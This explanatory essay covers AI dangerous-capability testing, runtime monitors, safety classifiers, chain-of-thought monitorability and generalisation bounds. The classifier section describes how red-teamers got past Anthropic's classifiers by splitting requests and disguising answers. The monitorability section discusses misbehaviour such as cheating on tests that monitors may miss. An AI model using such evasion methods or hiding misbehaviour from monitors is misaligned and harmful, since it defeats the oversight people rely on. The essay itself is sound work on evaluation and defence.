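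According to Newsroom America, the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such failures can support an argument that a model can't yet replace AI researchers, because research requires the kind of judgement needed to design a useful evaluation. They are much weaker evidence that a model can't hack, because it can usually check for itself whether an attack worked.

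### The Astra case

When testers can neither support an inability argument nor produce a witness, the result is "unknown". OpenAI had to act on such a result in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

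On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. The decision followed expert assessments and a few days of strong results in internal tests. It showed that OpenAI no longer had a good enough argument that Astra was below the Critical level, not that Astra had reached it.

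OpenAI treated the unknown as unsafe, so it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and monitored all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. If Astra had proved less capable, the pause would have delayed work unnecessarily. But waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly Critical model under weaker security, so the decision seems right. As more tests saturate, however, a "cannot rule out" decision becomes less informative about a particular model, since developers would have to say the same of every new one.

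On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating based on positive findings. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These attacks are witnesses, which other people can check by running them.

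The findings prove that Astra could break those particular systems. Concluding that it could break "many" critical systems is a generalisation, although a fairly plausible one after successes against two very different targets. The definition also rules out human help, so the findings count only to the extent that Astra did the work itself. OpenAI's published benchmark results came from a version with special access for defensive work and don't show what an ordinary user could have done.

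Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't refute OpenAI's findings, which include working attacks, since Irregular's targets may have been harder or its elicitation weaker. But it suggests that Astra does not always succeed against hardened systems.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to beat in April. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because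 of an unrelated technical fault. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that each model's success rate in this set-up is at least 76 percent.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the set-up. The models had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, and AISI gave them that goal without any guidance on how to reach it. They worked out new techniques and built their own tools. This is close to the second definition of Critical, but several conditions limit what the result proves:

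- **Disabled safeguards.** AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but the result doesn't show that a member of the public could get either model to do the same.
- **No defenders.** Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real security team time to notice. The result therefore doesn't show that the attack would succeed against an active defence.
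- **Unintended access.** A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The runs therefore don't prove that the models could have got in from outside. The mistake can't explain everything, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work in the simulation, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. All of these conditions made the test easier than an attack on a similarly protected real company. Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

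Elicitation also depends on the budget for each run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, which many criminals could afford. A test with a limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of the model's runs, and a tester might have recorded them as failures.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The test can still show that a weaker model has caught up with Astra, but it can no longer put an upper limit on the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are good evidence that it couldn't solve Zero Energy with the elicitation AISI used, but they don't put a general limit on what that model can do, because a criminal can choose a target with much weaker security.

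## Monitoring: the trade between false alarms and misses

Tests before release don't establish how a model will behave afterwards, so developers also monitor it in use. A monitor is a rule that judges a system's run from partial information. It may have to give a verdict before the run ends, and some events, such as the model's internal computations, may be hidden from it. A verdict of "unknown" is less useful from a monitor than from a verifier, because someone must still decide whether to interrupt the run.

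### What a finite run can settle

Runtime verification studies how to check a system while it runs. The theory treats a run as an endless sequence of states, of which the monitor has received only the beginning. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a logic with three verdicts. A requirement is satisfied if it will hold however the run continues, violated if it will fail however the run continues, and undecided otherwise.

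| Requirement | Can a finite run satisfy it? | Can a finite run violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the database | No | Yes |
| The agent eventually files a report | Yes | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Every request gets an answer within ten seconds | No | Yes |

The third requirement stays undecided because an answer could always come later, and a new request could always go unanswered. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a requirement monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle it. A monitorable requirement can still go without a verdict. The first requirement is monitorable, for example, but it stays undecided forever if the agent never deletes the database.

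Judging the parts of a requirement separately can lose information. "The light will be on at some point, or it will be off at some point" is certain to be true before the run begins, although neither half is settled. A monitor that combines only the verdicts on the two halves has two "undecided" verdicts and cannot tell that the whole is certain. Interval arithmetic loses information in the same way when it treats the two x's in x − x² as unrelated. Amjad and colleagues avoid the problem by combining sets of runs instead of verdicts.

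Bollig's monitors also allow for hidden events. They track all runs of a system model that are consistent with the observations so far. This set of runs is an outer bound on what may be happening, and the monitor reports a violation only if every run in it violates the requirement. In one example, a visible signal always follows an invisible error two steps later, so the monitor can detect the error. In another, runs with and without the error look identical, so the monitor never reaches a verdict. In a third, the signal always follows eventually, but with no limit on the delay.

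If the model is correct, such a monitor never gives a wrong verdict. But it reports a violation only once the violation is inevitable, which may be too late to save the database. A monitor that has to prevent harm must act while the verdict is still undecided, so it will sometimes be wrong.

### Enclosing what is normal

An image classifier always returns one of the classes it was trained on, even if the image shows something else. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that warns when a network processes an image in an unfamiliar way. For every training image that the network classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were on. In use, the monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern differs from every recorded pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons.

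The recorded patterns and their neighbours form an outer bound on the patterns from training. Patterns inside this bound count as normal, and the monitor warns only about those outside it, so enlarging the bound produces fewer false alarms and more misses. In reachability analysis, enlarging an outer bound produces more false alarms because the bound encloses what a system could do.

Cheng and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show the size of the effect. Their network misclassified 1.19 percent of the validation images, or 119 in every 10,000. The percentages they report imply these counts:

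| γ | Warnings per 10,000 images | Real errors among them | False alarms | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 16% |

With γ = 2, the monitor rarely gives a warning, and nearly a third of its warnings are about real errors. The researchers present this as a strength, but the monitor also misses 100 of the 119 errors. They add that a warning is always genuine, because the pattern really is unlike those from training. But an unfamiliar pattern doesn't always mean an error. With γ = 0, most of the warnings were about images that the network had classified correctly.

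*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses the neurons' values instead of their on-off patterns. It sorts the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster, which gives one box per cluster. In a small example with two neurons, one class has the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. The monitor accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training input had both high values at once. It rejects (0.05, 0.3), which is only 0.01 outside the box.

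A box monitor never rejects an input that researchers used to build it. If no further image from the known classes could enlarge the boxes, the monitor would raise no false alarms. Researchers cannot confirm from a finite set of images that the boxes are this complete, and even if they were, the monitor would still miss any unfamiliar image whose values fall inside a box.

To test the method, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the other classes as novel. When they added the known classes' test images to the boxes, the false alarms disappeared and detection of novel images often barely changed. On handwritten digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9 percent also removed every false alarm. They chose that figure using the test images, so new images could still cause false alarms.

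Adjusting a single monitor trades one kind of error for the other, but a better monitor can reduce both. On the digits, boxes on four layers caught more novel images and raised fewer false alarms than a tighter shape on one layer.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) makes the trade between false alarms and misses easier to adjust by replacing the accept-or-reject decision with a score. In its simplest form, the score is the number of monitored values that lie outside the best-fitting box, and an operator can decide how many such values to tolerate. One standard way to compare such detectors is to set each one's threshold so that it catches 95 percent of novel inputs, then measure how often it raises false alarms.

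### Shields

A shield checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to danger. Researchers often use shields in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and would otherwise try some dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that its shields enforce a safety specification as long as their simplified model of the surroundings is correct.

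In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues, 2026), a shield guards a small drone flying through a narrowing canyon. For each proposed action, the shield computes an outer bound on the set of states the drone could reach. It allows the action only if this bound touches no obstacle and the drone could return to its present state from anywhere within it. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over.

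A larger outer bound makes an activation monitor raise fewer alarms, but it makes a shield intervene more often. Suppose the drone is 1 metre from a wall and an action would move it 0.6 metres closer. If the shield assumes that wind could add up to 0.5 metres, the drone could travel 1.1 metres, so the shield blocks the action. On a calm day this is a false alarm. If the shield never allows an action, a learning controller also cannot find out how well that action works.

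Hadjiloizou and colleagues reduce such interventions by estimating the disturbance from recent flight data. Their shield covers disturbances within three standard deviations of the predicted average. If the wind has recently averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the shield would calculate that the drone in the example could travel at most 0.9 metres, and would allow the action. A sudden gust of 0.45 metres would push the drone into the wall.

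The researchers report that their method made the shield less restrictive in real flights without compromising safety. But the estimated range is no longer a guaranteed outer bound on the disturbance, so the shield can miss a danger. They acknowledge that the method does not cover a person abruptly pushing the drone.

A shield that works with probabilities also needs an upper bound on the risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that value iteration, a standard way of computing the risk of reaching danger, gives only a lower bound if it stops early. Suppose a robot has a 1 percent chance of crashing at every step, whatever it does. A crash is certain in the long run, but after ten rounds value iteration gives only the risk of a crash within ten steps, which is 9.6 percent. A shield based on that number would permit far too much risk, so the paper uses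 an upper bound instead.

### Thresholds and base rates

Most monitors for language models are trained models that give each run a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful runs but also flags more harmless ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the monitor's trade-off curve, usually called the ROC curve. Cheng and colleagues' three settings are points on such a curve, with detection rates of 69, 37 and 16 percent at false-alarm rates of 6.9, 1.6 and 0.4 percent, respectively.

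The curve alone does not tell an operator how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are harmful. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor detects 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. For a million actions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
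| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add only one real alarm to a total of more than 10,000 alarms. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

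The monitor is still informative. A flagged action is about 100 times as likely to be harmful as the average action, and an unflagged one is about 100 times less likely. There are 101 false alarms for each real one, so blocking every flagged action is worthwhile only if letting a harmful action through is more than 101 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of a rude reply. If people review each alarm first and take five minutes over it, they will need about 840 hours for the million actions.

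Test results can hide this problem. If half the examples in a test set are harmful, 99 percent of the same monitor's alarms will be correct. A published share of correct alarms therefore applies only where harm is as common as in the test. The detection and false-alarm rates carry over better, though they can change when the kinds of harmful and harmless runs change.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on one kind of error. Suppose a developer scores 999 harmless runs and raises an alarm only for scores above the 990th lowest. If the next harmless run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. In general, with n harmless runs and a limit of α, the threshold is the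 score in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

The guarantee holds for any scoring method and does not limit misses. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also have a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent, but it would catch only about 1 percent of harmful runs.

A developer who wants to limit misses has to calibrate on harmful runs instead. If the developer has 99 harmful runs and sets the monitor to raise an alarm at or above the lowest of their scores, the chance of missing the next harmful run is at most 1 percent. This does not limit the false-alarm rate. For a harm that has never occurred, there are no real examples to calibrate on, and made-up examples may differ from real ones.

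Both versions assume exchangeability, which means the new run was equally likely to appear anywhere among the calibration runs. An attacker who searches for harmful requests with low scores breaks this assumption. So does a change in who uses the system or what they use it for.

The limit also applies only to the average across all users. If 5 percent of users are biologists, a monitor could wrongly flag 20 percent of their requests and nobody else's, and still meet an overall limit of 1 percent.

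### Classifiers that block misuse

Anthropic uses monitors of this kind to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version with two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. The developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two-classifier version refused 0.38 percent of real queries and increased computation by 23 percent.

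Red-teamers got around the system by exploiting the fact that each classifier checked only part of the conversation. Some split a request into many harmless-looking fragments. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent unless read with the request. The successor system therefore evaluates the answer together with the request.

This "exchange classifier" needs more computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that needs less computation, screens everything, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't block a legitimate user, so that stage's threshold can be low. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the monitored model. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the exchange classifier.

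| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves a lot of compute, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. It refuses far fewer queries than the 2025 system, which refused 0.38 percent, but only about a third fewer than Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design. The two-stage system without the probe refused even fewer queries than the final version.

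The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so 0.05 percent is an upper bound on the share of queries refused by mistake. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, then at most 100 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct, and at least 400 would be false alarms. These may also affect some users more than others, since the researchers found that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

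A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final version had the fewest of these per query, but it had only one, which is too few for a firm ranking. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, 198,000 independent queries would turn up one vulnerability or none about 48 percent of the time, and if it were as vulnerable as the earlier design, about 12 percent of the time. Red-teamers adapt their queries, so the queries aren't independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

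Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. This is encouraging, but the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, and experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A classifier whose threshold is calibrated on one source of traffic can refuse a different share of another. For both the earlier design and the exchange classifier, the researchers chose thresholds that refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the earlier design refused 0.073 percent and the exchange classifier 0.038 percent. The lower rates favoured users, but the rates could also have been higher than on WildChat.

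These classifiers also have to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, which creates many chances for a false alarm. If a monitor checked each of 1,000 tokens with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly stop nearly 10 percent of harmless answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one isolated high score does not block an answer.

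Training also has to allow for unfinished answers. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful. If the training labels apply to whole answers, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm for the shared passage. The researchers instead give most weight to the places where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The probe can then give the opening a low score and raise it when the harmful part begins.

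### How much a model's reasoning reveals

Many language models write a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before answering. A monitor that reads it may find evidence that does not appear in the answer, such as a plan to cheat on a test. But a chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced the answer, so a harmless-looking one does not show that nothing was wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from the material it receives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint changed the first model's answer. The monitor sees only the chain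 of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the correct one.

Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths when the monitor received the chain of thought, and for most output lengths when the monitor received everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor received only actions and answers. Part of that advantage was real, because Astra's answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them, but some of the rest came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

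OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length, but remains in two of the tests. In one of these, on health questions, adding an opinion from the patient shifts Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seem unrelated to that opinion.

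The score combines the detection rate with the share of innocent runs that the monitor clears, so the score alone may not show which error has grown. The details suggest that missing evidence mainly causes misses. The monitor also raised false alarms on some impossible coding tasks because Sol's reasoning included shortcuts that Sol had tried and then abandoned.

Lower monitorability also makes other monitoring results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 percent of these, which gives 18 flags. Nine flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaves in 10 tasks and the monitor still catches 90 percent, or that it misbehaves in 20 and the monitor catches only 45 percent.

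Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so better behaviour probably explains at least part of the drop. To measure the misses directly, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the second case, 11 of the 9,991 unflagged runs would contain misbehaviour, and reviewers would need to read about 2,400 unflagged runs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 11.

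## When a cautious bound says nothing

An outer bound can't cause a miss, but it can be so large that it includes every possibility. For example, every image classifier is wrong on at most 100 percent of images. This is the trivial bound on an error rate, meaning the limit that holds without any analysis. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the trivial one. Someone with only a vacuous bound on a danger can't rule the danger out, which was also OpenAI's position with Astra in August 2026.

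### Vacuous, loose and useful

A loose bound is far from the truth but still excludes something. One way to measure how much is the share of the distance from the trivial bound to the truth that the bound recovers:

share recovered = (trivial bound − proved bound) / (trivial bound − truth).

A bound's score is the percentage of the distance from the trivial bound to the true value that it recovers, so an exact bound scores 100 percent and a vacuous one scores 0. A negative score counts as 0 because the trivial bound is still available. For the accuracy of Gross and colleagues' small transformers, the trivial lower bound is 0 and the true value is 0.9992. Their cubic proof scores 95 percent and their weakest proof scores 0.0003 percent. The weakest proof isn't vacuous, but it guarantees an accuracy far below that of random guessing, which is right about once in 64 tries. Many researchers therefore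 use random guessing as the trivial bound.

The measure requires the true value or a good estimate of it. A true error rate can't be below 0, so an upper bound of 40 percent recovers at least 60 percent of the distance from 100 percent to the true rate.

Whether a bound is useful also depends on how much error is acceptable for the decision. If the true error rate is 3 percent, a proved upper limit of 16 percent is enough for someone who can tolerate 20 percent, but it doesn't help someone who can tolerate only 5 percent.

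### How bounds become vacuous

Some of the surplus comes from ignoring how quantities depend on each other. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms of x − x² separately, even though both contain the same x, and the wrapping effect enlarges boxes for a similar reason.

A bound may also add up worst cases that never coincide. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an error of −1 or +1. The largest possible total is 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total is usually within 20 of zero, and the chance that it reaches 100 is about 1 in 10³⁰. A proof must still allow for a total of 100 unless someone can show that the errors are never all +1 at once.

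The problem is much worse when errors multiply. Suppose a method makes its range 1.2 times too wide at every layer of a network. After 50 layers the range is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times too wide:

| Error factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

Suppose a network outputs a probability that varies by only 0.01, and each layer widens the bound by a factor of 1.2. After 26 layers, the bound is wider than the full range from 0 to 1, so it is vacuous. The same compounding weakened Gross and colleagues' shortest accuracy proofs.

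Union bounds can also make a cautious bound vacuous. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For 20 independent faults with a chance of 0.1 percent each, the sum is 2 percent and the true chance is 1.98 percent. For 200 faults with a chance of 1 percent each, the sum is 200 percent, which is vacuous. If the 200 faults share one cause and always occur together, the true chance is only 1 percent.

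### Why classical generalisation bounds exceed 100 percent

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how often a trained model will be wrong on new examples, based on its results on the training examples. It assumes that both sets of examples come from the same source. For a model chosen before the examples are seen, the chance that m random examples understate its error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). With 55,000 examples, we can be 95 percent confident that such a model's true error rate is at most about half a percentage point above the measured one.

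This formula doesn't apply to a trained model, because training chooses the model to fit those very examples. The standard remedy is a union bound over every model that training could have produced. If there are N of them, and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong, the limit on the gap is

ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks on 55,000 images to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had 471,000 parameters. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, there are about 2 to the power of 15 million possible networks, and the formula limits the gap to 975 percentage points.

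Classical theory often replaces ln N with a quantity based on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. This doesn't help here because the best known upper limits on these networks' VC dimension were between 26 million and 187 million, hundreds of times the number of images.

An experiment with random labels shows why no refinement of this approach would work. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of almost the same size on images labelled by coin toss. It was wrong on 0.7 percent of the training images but 50.8 percent of new ones. A bound that depends only on a network's design and training error must also hold for this network, so it can't be much below 50 percent for any network with the same design and the same training error.

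### The first bounds below 100 percent

Dziugaite and Roy got an error bound below 100 percent with a PAC-Bayes bound, which takes account of the particular weights that training found. They bounded the average error of a network that adds fresh random noise to its weights every time it runs. The bound replaces ln N with the KL divergence, which measures how far the noisy weights are from a distribution fixed before training and centred on the network's random starting weights. The divergence can be small if the network still works with a lot of noise, because its weights then don't need to be exact.

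For the network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits instead of 15 million. This gave an error bound of 16.1 percent, while the noisy network's actual error was about 3.4 percent. The bound covers 87 percent of the distance from 100 percent error to the actual error, or 73 percent of the distance if we start from random guessing. For the network trained on random labels, the bound was 135 percent, which is reasonable because that network had learned nothing that carried over to new images.

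These bounds apply to the noisy networks, which make about twice as many errors as the originals. They are also much looser than the upper limit from an ordinary test, which was only half a percentage point above the measured error with 10,000 new images. Someone who only wants to know the error rate is therefore better off setting aside some examples for testing. A generalisation bound is more useful for explaining why a network works on new data, or when there are no examples to spare.

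### Bounds for language models

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models counted each document as one example. Because there were relatively few documents, researchers had to compress the models so heavily that the models wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. On a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, they proved that a compressed version of LLaMA2-7B picks the wrong next token at most 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing.

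The guarantee covers only what would happen if someone redrew each next token after the same context, the passage that precedes it in the collection. It doesn't cover new contexts, such as a user's conversation or an attacker's prompt. Lotfi and colleagues found that the quantity they bound correlates closely with how well GPT-2 models do on other tasks, but the guarantee doesn't extend to those tasks.

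The bounds also do not rank models reliably. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 was 58.3 percent, worse than the smaller model's, because the larger model's compressed file is bigger.

A bound can also be non-vacuous without showing that a model has learned much. For a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, Lotfi and colleagues proved an upper bound of 10.47 bits on the average loss per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The same method gives a bound of 10.5 bits for a table of how often each token follows another.

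Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models of different sizes, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They used a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens, and their bounds improve as models grow. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound for a compressed version of the model is at most 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing gives about 11 nats, so the bound covers roughly 80 percent of the distance from random guessing to the training loss. It is still loose in practice, because a loss of 3.8 nats is like choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for a loss of 2 nats. Finzi and colleagues add that bounding the quality of what models write may be more relevant than bounding their loss on natural text.

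The amount of data alone can determine whether a bound is vacuous. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound on the loss of GPT-2 small of 20.11 bits with 32,000 calibration samples and 14.84 bits with 200,000. Random guessing gives about 15.62 bits, so the first bound is vacuous and the second is not. Even the second covers only about 9 percent of the gap between random guessing and the measured loss of 7.37 bits.

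*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the choice of a prompt instead of the choice of weights. There are far fewer possible prompts than possible weights, but there can still be too many for the bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and with 100 examples the formula above limits the gap to 105 percentage points. If a language model assigned sensible prompts a probability of about e⁻² per token, and we gave likely prompts a larger share of δ, the limit for a sensible prompt would fall to 46 points.

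The newest bounds cover models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They trained a "teacher" without limiting its size, then trained a "student" to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five values. Only the final change to the student counts towards the bound, regardless of how the researchers found it.

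The students kept 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy, and their changes were on average 14,796 times as compressible as the teachers'. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the proved accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy and higher than the original model's accuracy. The compression was essential because the penalty in the bound grows with the square root of the compressed size. A penalty of 7 percentage points for a student would be about 850 points for a typical teacher.

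As with the digit networks, a test would give a tighter limit. With 4,096 new questions, the lower limit on accuracy would be about 2 points below the measured score. Zhu and colleagues note that their bounds fail if the model's users ask different kinds of questions, and that nobody has shown that enough compression is possible for much larger models.

### Best guesses instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must bound the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones, and proving that a pattern is absent is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is clearly the best guess.

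The research centre's alternative is a heuristic explanation. It gives a best guess based on the assumption that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and the guess can change when someone finds another connection. When the researchers applied this approach to the transformers that Gross and colleagues had studied, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

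To judge an explanation, the researchers add the surprise it contains to the surprise that remains once we have it, both in bits. Their example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It returns "true" for all 256 combinations, and the question is why:

| What the explanation includes | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total | Estimated chance of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
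| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 25% |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 22% |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0% |

The last explanation is a proof. The two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them is always true.

If "false" were a dangerous output, the earlier estimates would have been false alarms. A missed connection can just as easily cause an underestimate. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses, but if the failures share a cause, both could fail together once in 1,000.

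The researchers therefore need another standard for a good estimate. Their *Research update* proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its guesses are predictably too low, for example, it should raise them. This standard removes known biases but doesn't limit the error from a connection that nobody has found.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates on three small transformers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs of a given type, such as Python code or Spanish words. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Ordinary sampling would usually find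 no cases where the token was the top choice, and the rule of three would then give the same upper limit, about 1 in 22,000, for every such token.

They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling**, applied here to the model's inputs, favours those that produce the token.
- **Activation extrapolation** fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often it would produce the token. The best version splits the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

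Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which would not be available for a real danger. Their scoring rule also penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

They remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't need to find a bad input. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash's outputs as random.

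*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because parts that are uncorrelated may still depend on each other. These errors are only tendencies, so neither estimate is a bound.

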